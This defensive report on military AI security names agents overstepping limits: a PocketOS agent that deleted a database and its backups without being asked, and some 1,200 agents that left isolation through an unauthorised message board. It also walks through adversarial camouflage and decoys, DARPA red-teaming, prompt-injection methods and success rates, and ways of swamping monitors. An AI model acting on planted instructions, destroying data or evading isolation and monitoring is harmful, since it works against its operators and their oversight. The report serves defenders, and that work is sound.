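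According to the 2026 white paper *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD*, good results in normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model will behave once an adversary is active.

The tester should first decide how much the attacker knows. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names four levels of access, which usually have these meanings:

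- White-box: the attacker has the model's weights and design.
- Grey-box: the attacker has part of this information, such as the type of model.
- Black-box: the attacker can send inputs to the model and see its answers.
- Hidden-box: the attacker can do neither, and has to practise on a different model.

A drone needs a white-box test because the enemy may capture it. A recogniser that stays in a guarded building may also need one, since an attack developed on an accessible model can work on another, as the National Academies point out.

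The test should then cover several kinds of deception, because each gives the model a different problem.

| Deception | Example | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Digital change | Altered pixel values in a stored photograph | Any |
| Printed pattern | A patterned sheet on a truck's roof | Missed object or wrong label |
| Camouflage | Netting over an aircraft, or canvas that changes a ship's outline | Missed object |
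| Decoy | An inflatable tank, or a transmitter that imitates a radar | False alarm |

Digital tests are cheap enough to run by the thousand, which makes them good for finding weaknesses before anyone prints a pattern. Testers can also use simulation to search automatically for combinations of conditions that cause failures. Neither method replaces field trials, in which testers should vary distance, angle, light and weather and include scenes without deception. Just three distances, three angles, three kinds of light and two kinds of weather make 54 combinations.

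Each trial of a printed pattern needs a comparison with a plain sheet of the same size. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the pattern fooled the model or the sheet just covered the truck. If a plain sheet works just as well, the enemy doesn't need to know anything about the model.

The results should list misses and false alarms separately. If only 10 of 1,000 scenes contain a target, a model that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but misses every target. The acceptable balance between misses and false alarms depends on the mission. The National Academies suggest that a surveillance system may need to find as many targets as possible, while a system that selects targets for weapons may need fewer false alarms even if it misses more targets. Testers should set the model's alarm threshold before the trial, because a developer who can change it afterwards can make either number look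 good.

Small trials cannot show that a model's miss rate is very low. If a model finds all 20 disguised vehicles in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 independent trials without a miss, and frames from the same flight are not independent.

The tester should repeat the tests after each update to the model or the sensor's software. A sensor update may change the images slightly and make the model less accurate. The repeated tests should include both the deceptions that worked before and new ones that the developer has not seen, since a developer can train a model to resist a familiar set without making it much harder to fool in general. This retesting adds to the cost of every update.

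### Two sensors

A second sensor can make deception harder, but the benefit depends on how the sensors fail and how the system combines them. Suppose a camera model misses 5% of vehicles and an infrared model misses 10%. If either model can raise the alarm and their errors are independent, the system misses 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of vehicles. The enemy then paints a pattern on its vehicles that raises the camera model's misses to 60% and leaves the infrared model unaffected. The system now misses 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% of vehicles, twelve times as many as before. It still finds 94% of them, compared with 40% for the camera model alone.

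Suppose the enemy prints the pattern on a cover that also traps heat, and the infrared model's misses rise to 50%. If the errors are still independent, joint misses reach 30%. But they may not be, because a cover that fits one vehicle well probably hides it from both sensors. In the worst case, the camera also misses every vehicle that the infrared model misses, and joint misses reach 50%. The tester therefore has to run both sensors on the same vehicles at the same time, because multiplying results from separate tests would understate joint misses if the errors overlap in this way.

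If either sensor can raise the alarm, the system also produces the false alarms of both. The alternative is to require both to agree. Suppose the camera raises an alarm in 2% of empty scenes and the infrared model in 3%. The table also includes a dummy tank that fools the camera 70% of the time and the infrared model 5% of the time when cold and 60% with a heater inside. All the figures assume that the two sensors' errors are independent.

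| | Either may raise the alarm | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles missed, no deception | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| Vehicles missed, pattern that fools the camera | 6% | 64% |
| Vehicles missed, cover that fools both | 30% | 80% |
| False alarms, empty scenes | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| False alarms, cold dummy | 71.5% | 3.5% |
| False alarms, heated dummy | 88% | 42% |

If 100 of 10,000 scenes contain a vehicle and nobody is using deception, the first rule finds nearly all 100 but raises about 490 false alarms, so about 17% of its alarms are correct. The second finds about 86 vehicles and raises about 6 false alarms. The first rule suits a system that flags scenes for an analyst who has time to check them. The second is safer when an alarm could lead to an attack, but a cheap heater removes much of its advantage.

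### GARD and SABER

DARPA has worked on this problem since 2019, when it launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Earlier defences mostly protected models against specific, predefined attacks, and DARPA (2019) wanted defences that worked more broadly.

GARD's testing tools are probably its most lasting products. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed for running the same attacks against different defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that began outside the programme. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that GARD also used a public set of photographs of printed adversarial patterns in real surroundings. In March 2024, a senior official said that DARPA had transferred GARD technology to DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

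These tools made it easier to compare defences, but they did not show how a complete military system would perform against a real enemy. DARPA designed SABER, announced in March 2025, to measure that. Its red team attacks existing military systems in the field, using printed objects, mathematical attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare. The team may attack any part that affects the AI, including sensors, data links and the data used for retraining. It starts without passwords or model weights and has to obtain them. SABER assesses vulnerabilities and gives feedback to the teams that operate the systems, but it does not build defences.

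*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, lidar (which measures distance with a laser) and radar, while each drone will probably have only a camera and a thermal sensor. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, and the first experiment uses only existing tools to set a baseline.

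The programme scores its red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the baseline by the end of each exercise.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the attacks do more damage. Suppose a is 0.5 and the other two weights are 0.25. An attack that halves a vehicle's speed, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.2, scores 2.5. If the team learns to mount the same attack in a quarter of the time and at a quarter of the cost, the score rises by 39%, to about 3.5, although the vehicle goes no slower. Cheaper attacks are dangerous, but a commander would also want to see P on its own.

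The first contracts began in February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the original 24-month timetable is counted from February 2026, the vehicle exercise would end in February 2027 and the drone exercise in November 2027.

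DARPA has published SABER's design but apparently no success rates. Participants in the exercises need a secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so the lack of published rates doesn't show whether the attacks are working.

### Whether laboratory attacks matter in the field

Sceptics argue that laboratory attacks rarely work in the field. According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. The National Academies judged that attacks requiring full access to a model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. In the tests on commercial cars, attacks that had looked reliable in research often failed.

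An enemy may also be able to fool a detector without a mathematically designed pattern. Scharre (2023) describes in *Four Battlegrounds* how a DARPA team spent six days training a detector on US Marines walking around. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. A model with broader training would probably do better, but these disguises cost almost nothing and required no knowledge of the model's weights.

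Decoys have also been used in war. *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (Hudson, 2022) reports a Ukrainian official's claim that wooden copies of rocket launchers drew at least 10 Russian cruise missiles. The decoys probably fooled people watching drone video, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. But a model trained to recognise launchers from the air has much the same information as those people, and it can't investigate why a launcher has not moved for a week.

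The sceptics are probably right about finely calculated patterns when the attacker has never had access to the model. Their argument doesn't apply to nets, dummies and heaters, and it is weaker once the enemy has captured a drone and can practise on its model. A defender with a small test budget should therefore start field trials with cheap disguises and decoys, then try printed patterns on systems that the enemy could capture. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models, which a force would hold back until war so that the enemy can't study them in peacetime. Those models would need the same trials, on a range where the enemy can't watch.

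## Limiting what manipulated language models and agents can do

Prompt injection needs only ordinary sentences placed where a language model will read them, which takes less effort than printing a pattern or building a decoy. No known defence reliably prevents it, so a defender also has to limit what the model can do once someone has manipulated it.

### How prompt injection works

Suppose a clerk at the depot asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure about brake pads. Near the end, the brochure includes a request for any AI that reads it to describe these brake pads as the best on the market.

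1. The assistant's software fetches the brochure.
2. The software joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the brochure into one prompt.
3. The model processes the prompt as a single sequence and predicts what text should come next.
4. Because the supplier's sentence reads like an instruction, the model may act on it and praise the brake pads.
5. The clerk takes the praise for the assistant's own assessment.

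The supplier never logged in to anything. The harm here is a biased summary, but if the assistant could place orders, the same weakness might lead it to buy the brake pads.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software has a similar problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

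A language model has no equivalent. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The developer's instructions and the supplier's sentence pass through the same weights. A developer can label the brochure as outside material, but the label is just more text in the prompt, so it makes the model less likely to obey the brochure but doesn't rule it out.

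A rule against following instructions in documents wouldn't work, because users often want the model to follow them. A mechanic, for example, might ask the model to work through the steps in a repair manual. The model has to infer from context which instructions the user wants it to follow, and an attacker can write text that misleads it.

In an analysis published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Defenders can make an attack less likely and less harmful, but some risk will remain. If a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

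This is an expert's judgement about how current models work, not a proof. A future model might process instructions and documents through separate channels, but an agency deploying agents now can't count on that.

### Evidence from attacks and tests

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. An outsider could send an email that caused Copilot to leak private information without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The attack required three conditions: Copilot read a stranger's email, had access to private files and had a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the attack, even if the model remained just as easy to mislead.

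Competitions give a better idea of how often attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 scenarios. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. When the researchers reran the strongest attacks as a standard test, nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

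*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks got past their defence, but they had generally used a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, improved them in response to the results, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules, rather than prompt injection. The researchers also had more skill and computing power than many attackers. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust any defence whose developer tested it only against old attacks.

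Newer models seem to resist better, though none is immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest that tested 13 models with text planted in material such as emails and documents. An attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least.

These rates are far below the 79% to 91% that *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* reports for carefully crafted attacks. A contest average includes many weak attempts by people who are still learning. Defenders should therefore ask who carried out the attacks before relying on any success rate.

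### Why a low success rate is not enough

At 1% per independent attempt, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

An attacker who sends the depot one email each working day will make 100 attempts in about five months, at almost no cost. The depot would need to limit the attacker's chance of success to about 0.05% per attempt, or 1 in 2,000, to keep the chance that at least one succeeds below 5%.

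Real attempts are not independent. If an attacker sends the same text 100 times, every attempt may fail for the same reason, so the calculation overstates the risk. It understates the risk when an attacker can see what happened and improve the next attempt. Learning from failures can also expose the attacker, and David C suggests looking for failed tool calls as an early sign.

### Defences that reduce the chance and defences that reduce the harm

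Some defences make manipulation less likely. Others accept that it will sometimes succeed and limit the damage.

| Defence | Effect on the chance of manipulation | Effect on the harm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Lowers it | None | Attackers can reword the text |
| Training and marking of outside text | Lowers it | None | No guarantee against new attacks |
| Output filter | None | Blocks some bad answers and actions | A harmful action may look normal |
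| Minimum privileges | None | Caps what the agent can do | The job requires some privileges |
| Separate handling of untrusted content | Lowers it for the part that acts | Keeps tools away from the part that reads | False facts still get through |
| Isolation | Lowers it if it blocks outside sources | Limits leaks and spread | Most useful agents need connections |
| Human approval | None | Stops some bad actions in advance | Reviewers get tired or hurried |
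| Shut-off | None | Shortens an attack | Cannot undo what has already happened |

#### Filters and training

An input filter looks for hostile text before it reaches the model. The simplest filters block known phrases, but David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A second language model used as a filter can recognise more variations, but it may also be open to manipulation, and running it on every document takes computing power.

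False alarms are another problem. Suppose the depot receives 10,000 documents a month, 10 of them hostile. Its filter catches 90% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter will stop nine hostile documents and raise about 100 false alarms, so staff will find that only about 8% of the documents it flags are hostile. One hostile document a month will still reach the model.

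An output filter checks what the model is about to send or do. Ordinary code can often do this better than another model. For example, a rule that lets the agent email only addresses on a list works the same way however persuasive the planted text is. But the rule won't catch an unnecessary order sent to a supplier on the list.

Developers can also train a model to give its official instructions priority over anything in a document, or mark outside text to help the model recognise it. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. Both methods are worthwhile because they stop many casual attacks without extra work for staff. But a good test result shows only how that version of the model handled the attacks in the test.

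#### Minimum privileges

An agent should have only the privileges its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires them. Removing one of the four tools from the depot's agent removes three of its 12 attack paths, however the model behaves. The depot can also restrict the remaining tools. If the ordering tool has a spending limit of $2,000 a day and staff check the orders every five working days, a manipulated agent can waste at most $10,000 between checks.

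David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the depot's agent is reading a supplier's email, it could do only what the supplier may do, such as submit a quotation. The rule is easy to understand and would prevent many attacks. Applied strictly, it would also stop the agent from ordering parts in response to an email, which is much of its job, so the depot would have to give that step to a person or a separate program.

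Many organisations don't restrict agents this carefully. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate says that agents in current deployments often don't have their own identities. An agent that uses its user's login can do anything the user can, and the records may not show which of them acted. Pillai recommends giving each agent its own identity. John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT would also replace standing privileges with temporary ones for each task. Both companies sell to the government, but the Five Eyes cyber agencies give much the same advice.

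Tight privileges also limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes. At PocketOS, which supplies software to car businesses, an agent that nobody had manipulated ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting an entire database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to delete things without asking a user to confirm.

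#### Separate handling of untrusted content

A stronger design divides the work between a part that reads and a part that acts. At the depot, one model with no access to tools could read suppliers' emails and fill in a form with the part number, quantity and price. Ordinary code would check that the part exists and that the price is normal. A second model, or a simple program, would then place the order using only the form. The form would have no field for a planted instruction, so the instruction would never reach the part with the ordering tool. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH published what was, according to David C, one of the first major papers on preventing prompt injection through design.

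The separation is weaker if the form has a free-text box, because the reading model could copy the planted instruction into it. It also doesn't stop a supplier from falsely claiming that a part is about to run out, since that claim fits on the form. Some tasks don't fit on a form. For example, an agent that has to understand a mechanic's long description of a strange noise needs the mechanic's own words. Separation is best suited to routine work with a few predictable fields, such as orders, bookings and leave requests.

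#### Isolation

Isolation keeps an agent away from systems and networks it doesn't need. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio recommends configuring the network to allow connections only to specific data sources. "Don't rely on the instructions you've given AI to provide the guardrails," he said at an industry event in December 2026, as MeriTalk reported. A network block still works after an attacker has manipulated the model, whereas an instruction in the prompt may not.

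An isolated agent can still leak data through any connection that remains open. Even a tool meant only for reading, such as web search, may let data out, because the agent can put private information into a search. Isolation can also fail in ways its designers didn't expect. Before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Defenders should therefore test whether an agent can get out rather than assume that the network diagram is correct.

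#### Human approval

Human approval can stop a harmful action regardless of why the agent proposed it. If an attack has a 1% chance of producing a false order and a clerk catches 90% of false orders, the chance of a completed false order falls to 0.1% per attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one completed false order falls from 63% to about 10%.

The clerk will catch 90% only with enough time and information. If the agent proposes 200 orders a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all will take almost seven hours. A hurried clerk may start approving everything. The depot could instead require approval only for new suppliers, unusual parts and large sums. Checking ten such orders a day would take 20 minutes.

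The approval screen should show the supplier, the price and the original email, not just the agent's summary, because a manipulated model may write a misleading one. The agent also should not decide which actions need approval. A second AI agent is a weaker check than a person, since text that manipulates one model may also manipulate the other.

#### Shut-off

Staff need a way to stop an agent without its cooperation, such as cancelling its credentials or blocking its network connection. They also need to act quickly. If an agent acts once a second and staff take ten minutes to respond to an alarm, it can take 600 actions in that time. A limit of one action a minute would reduce that to ten.

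Appgate is developing a switch that would automatically quarantine an agent when its behaviour departs from normal. This would be faster than waiting for a person, but false alarms could shut down an agent that people depend on. An enemy might also provoke unusual behaviour to switch off a network's defences during an attack. Pillai suggests keeping a person involved in the decision for mission-critical systems, though this would slow the shut-off. Switching off an agent will not recall an email it has sent or restore files it has deleted, so the most destructive actions need approval in advance.

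For most agents, a defender should start by restricting the agent's privileges and limiting each tool with ordinary code, because neither measure depends on the model recognising an attack. Human approval can then cover the few dangerous actions that remain. Filters and training also help, but they do not justify giving an agent more power.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks into five groups and illustrates each with a scenario.

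| Risk group | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A poor set-up leaves openings | A customer-support agent relies on old permission checks, and an attacker uses it to reach billing and refunds |
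| Behaviour | An agent acts in a way its designers did not intend | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread a fault | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks, overload the system and accept each other's false outputs |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs don't show which one made the mistake |

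The procurement scenario closely resembles the case of the depot's agent. The organisation grants the agent broad access to avoid delays and reviews that access only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's output. When the attacker uses the agent's access, the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The organisation could have limited the damage by reviewing the agent's privileges regularly and checking its authority for each request.

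The agencies' recommendations cover the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. The agencies advise organisations to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a register of agents and refuse access to any that are not on it. Credentials should expire when a task ends. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs of its actions. When it is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person.

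The agencies say that the people who design or run the system should decide when it needs a person's approval. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they would accept approval by several agents, but this is effective only to the extent that the agents differ from one another.

The agencies also advise organisations to start small, expand an agent's access gradually and withdraw it if the agent fails. They warn that gaps in current test methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. They recommend putting resilience and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until those methods improve. They say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should consider whether a simpler solution, such as abolishing a pointless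 process, would work.

The guidance is sound, but it is long and doesn't rank most of its recommendations. A small team might therefore spend months on agent registers and reputation scores while its agent still has permission to delete the database. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is probably the most valuable, because it limits the harm even if the team gets some other controls wrong.

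### Military plans for agents

Some military uses fit that advice. Many of the agents on GenAI.mil probably do small tasks, such as helping with travel forms, where mistakes are easy to correct.

Army Cyber Command's plans are much harder to reconcile with the guidance, because running, defending and attacking networks is not low-risk work. Moving commercial models onto secret and top-secret networks could also give agents access to sensitive data. NSA, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of DOD. The guidance acknowledges that agents already support mission-critical work in the defence sector.

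The command does follow some of the agencies' other advice. Its commander says it keeps a person in the loop, and it is extending the agents' independence task by task. The agencies recommend a similarly gradual deployment, but they would begin with safer tasks.

The best argument for going further is speed. Russian hackers have partly automated their attacks, and a defence that waits for a person to approve every step may be too slow. An agent that quickly disconnects an infected computer could prevent more harm than it causes. But an agent that defends a network has to read material that intruders can influence, such as filenames and log entries, and it needs powerful privileges to respond. An agent that attacks a network reads files on the enemy's computers, where the enemy can plant any text.

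A reasonable compromise is to set approval requirements for each type of action rather than for each agent. A defensive agent could disconnect one computer on its own, since staff can reconnect it in minutes, but it should need human approval to change the firewall for a whole base. It also needs a limit on how many computers it can disconnect in an hour, or an attacker could use it to shut down the network one machine at a time. An offensive agent should need approval before any action whose effects could spread beyond the intended target, because nobody can reverse that spread.

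### The AI INSIGHT Act

US law may eventually require some of these controls. On 18 November 2026, House Republicans introduced the Improving Nonhuman-Agent Security, Identification, Governance, Handling and Traceability Act, or AI INSIGHT Act, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The bill would require federal agencies to identify and monitor their AI agents and control the agents' access to systems and data. Its sponsor, Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, told ExecutiveGov that agencies would also be able to shut an agent off. CISA would provide guidance and technical help.

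These requirements match the three gaps Pillai described: agents without identities, little visibility into what they do, and no quick way to disable them. They would mainly reduce the harm from a manipulated agent, without making its model any harder to manipulate.

As of early December 2026, the bill appears to have gone no further than its introduction. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January, it will lapse and someone would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A similar bill could still attract support from both parties. In November, Democratic and Republican members launched a House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write AI bills.

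The AI INSIGHT Act would not cover military agents even if it passed, because it applies to federal civilian systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from September, might affect the military indirectly. It would set federal standards to help businesses and agencies see and stop dangerous agents on their networks (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Those contractors could include the companies that supply DOD's agents.

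## Authorising AI systems and keeping them defended in use

DOD already requires an official to authorise every military AI system, including agents, before it can run. This authorisation to operate is the official's formal decision to accept the system's remaining security risk. DOD reaches the decision through its Risk Management Framework, a process for all its computer systems. DOD's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts this process to AI. DOD announced a successor to the framework in September 2025, but a software instruction from August 2026 still relies on the guide.

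### Taking a system through the process

The owner of the depot's ordering agent, for example, first sets the boundary, which encloses everything that one authorisation covers. Inside it, the Department of Defense separates the model from the infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, storage, networks and services that host it. The infrastructure needs an authorisation, while the model needs only a security assessment, and the evidence from that assessment goes into the infrastructure's file.

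The depot might put the agent's server, model and ordering tool inside the boundary. The stock database and mail system belong to other systems, so each connection to them needs a written agreement describing what passes over it and on whose authority. These agreements make network defenders less likely to mistake the agent's activity for an intruder's. But suppliers' emails can influence the agent from outside the boundary, so the owner should check the boundary against the map of outside influence.

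Next the owner categorises the system by how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. For the depot, integrity might rate high, because a false maintenance record could put an unsafe truck on the road. Availability might rate low if clerks can still order by hand. DOD recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every reauthorisation, because they may justify a higher category. For example, an agent that can work out which units are short of parts may need a higher confidentiality rating.

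The category determines a starting list of controls, which are safeguards such as account limits and audit logs. The guide lists more than 100 controls for AI systems in use and marks whether each applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. An owner must document any departure from the starting list in the system's security plan.

Many controls can be inherited from another system that already provides them. Suppose 120 controls apply to the depot's agent and its cloud platform provides 70, such as guarded buildings and encrypted storage. The depot has to supply only the other 50. But the platform's controls don't cover the depot's own choices, such as which mailbox the agent reads. If an inherited control fails, it also fails for every other system that relies on it.

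Next, staff scan the infrastructure, fix any high or critical findings, and retest the model in case the fixes changed how it runs. The model's file should include its source, training background, bill of materials, scan results and test results. The department acknowledges there is no universal standard for how much evidence is enough. Scanners mostly find known software flaws, so the depot should add results from its own prompt injection tests, and a drone's owner should add results from deception trials.

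Remaining weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists each weakness and how and when the owner will fix it. DOD expects owners to close these entries, but nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection. An accurate entry for it would describe the limits on the agent's tools and the remaining risk, and the authorising official would have to justify accepting that risk.

The official can then authorise the system, refuse, or authorise it with conditions. Systems that skipped steps or lack evidence can be authorised only with conditions. Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, although performance should inform their decision. This division of responsibility is awkward for AI because an attack can also be a performance failure, as when a net over a truck fools a recogniser, and someone has to be responsible for it.

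After authorisation, the security team monitors the system and reviews its controls at least once a year. DOD also offers continuous authorisation, which depends on constant monitoring and active defence, but in July 2025 it had not yet defined the criteria for AI. When staff retire the system, they must destroy the model's data, weights, containers and test results. The test results need as much care as the weights, because a report on which disguises fooled a recogniser would be very useful to an enemy.

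### What the guide leaves open

The guide does not apply retroactively, but the Department of Defense asks owners of existing systems to use it when they update those systems, where feasible, and in their annual reviews. An older system such as Maven could therefore run for some time before its owner applies the guide.

The larger limit is that owners decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. They need some freedom, since a drone and a chatbot need different protection. But an owner under pressure to deploy has a reason to judge an expensive control infeasible, and two organisations could protect the same model quite differently. The authorising official is the main check on these decisions, and needs to know enough about AI to notice missing controls.

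The guide also leaves out performance standards and "zero trust", an approach that checks every request, even from inside the network. It has little on agents. Its separate monitoring table has only five controls, and it largely leaves DOD's AI office and system owners to decide how often to check performance and what thresholds should trigger action.

The advice has become a requirement for AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. For proprietary software development, DOD organisations may use only AI services that were developed with the guide's security requirements and have formal approval. Teams must record which models and versions they used, treat AI-written code as unverified, and have a person approve AI changes to security-critical functions.

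In August 2025 NIST published a plan for overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. The proposed overlays cover generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. DOD's guide sorts controls by life-cycle stage instead, so the depot has to work out which ones matter most for an agent. An overlay for agents would give the depot a better starting point.

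In 2023, Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation with "Secure by Design", which makes the team delivering a system responsible for its cyber risk throughout its life. Australia's Information Security Manual is closer to the American process, with an authorising officer who accepts the remaining risk before a system runs. The British approach suits models that change often, but it puts more trust in teams that also have to meet delivery deadlines.

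### Watching a system in use

DOD policy requires monitoring, though an authorising official may accept the risk of going without it if the reasons are documented. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed 10 officials, each involved in a different military AI project, and three did not know whether their project would have continuous monitoring after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

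An ordinary server log might show that the depot's agent placed an order, but not why. To reconstruct an attack, the depot needs to record:

- who made the request, and under which identity the agent acted
- the exact version of the model and its instructions
- the documents the model read, and where they came from
- every tool call, including those that failed or that a control blocked
- who approved the action, and what the approval screen showed them.

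Text logs take up little space. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and each record is 20 kilobytes, a year of logs takes about 73 gigabytes. Drone video takes far more, so operators may keep only the frames around each detection. The agent must not be able to alter the logs, as the Five Eyes guidance also recommends. The logs also need protection from theft, because they contain everything staff asked and everything the model read.

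Most signs of manipulation also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More failed tool calls | Someone is refining a prompt injection | A password has expired |
| Orders or messages to new recipients | Planted text is steering the agent | The depot has a new supplier |
| Similar queries from many accounts | Model extraction | A class is doing an exercise |
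| A flood of meaningless inputs | Someone is trying to sway the output or exhaust the monitoring | A sensor is faulty |
| Fewer detections in one area | Decoys or camouflage | Fog, or an empty road |
| Different answers to fixed test questions | Someone has replaced the model | The supplier has updated it |

A baseline helps separate the two. Suppose the agent proposes 500 orders a week and clerks normally reject 2%, or about 10. If nothing has changed, the chance of 20 or more rejections in a week is about 0.3%, so an alarm set at 20 would go off by accident roughly once in six years. But an attack that produces a single false order would not trigger it, so the depot also needs fixed rules for dangerous actions.

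Attackers can also target monitoring itself. The Department of Defense warns of queries and inputs meant to make monitoring more expensive. If every odd input goes to an analyst, an attacker can hide the real attack among thousands of decoys. Grouping similar alerts and limiting how often each source can send inputs would reduce the problem.

### Switching off, restoring and retraining

The authorisation should name the people who may switch a model off, so that this is settled before an attack. The guide's controls include an emergency shut-off but don't assign the authority to use it. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) quotes Representative Don Bacon's complaint that DOD suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

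A sensible arrangement would let the security officer on duty suspend the depot's agent immediately for a few hours. The depot's commander would decide on any longer suspension, and the authorising official could withdraw permission altogether. For a drone's recogniser, the operator may be the only person who can act in time. A sudden stop mid-mission could be dangerous, so the operator needs a fallback, such as returning to manual control. People have to practise the fallback, or they will come to depend on the model too much to switch it off.

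Restoring an earlier version is usually the fastest repair. The Department of Defense suggests containers, which package a model with the software it needs so that staff can restore both together. The department also lists both keeping previous configurations and removing previous versions of software, which an owner can do by deleting the old version from the live system and keeping a protected copy elsewhere.

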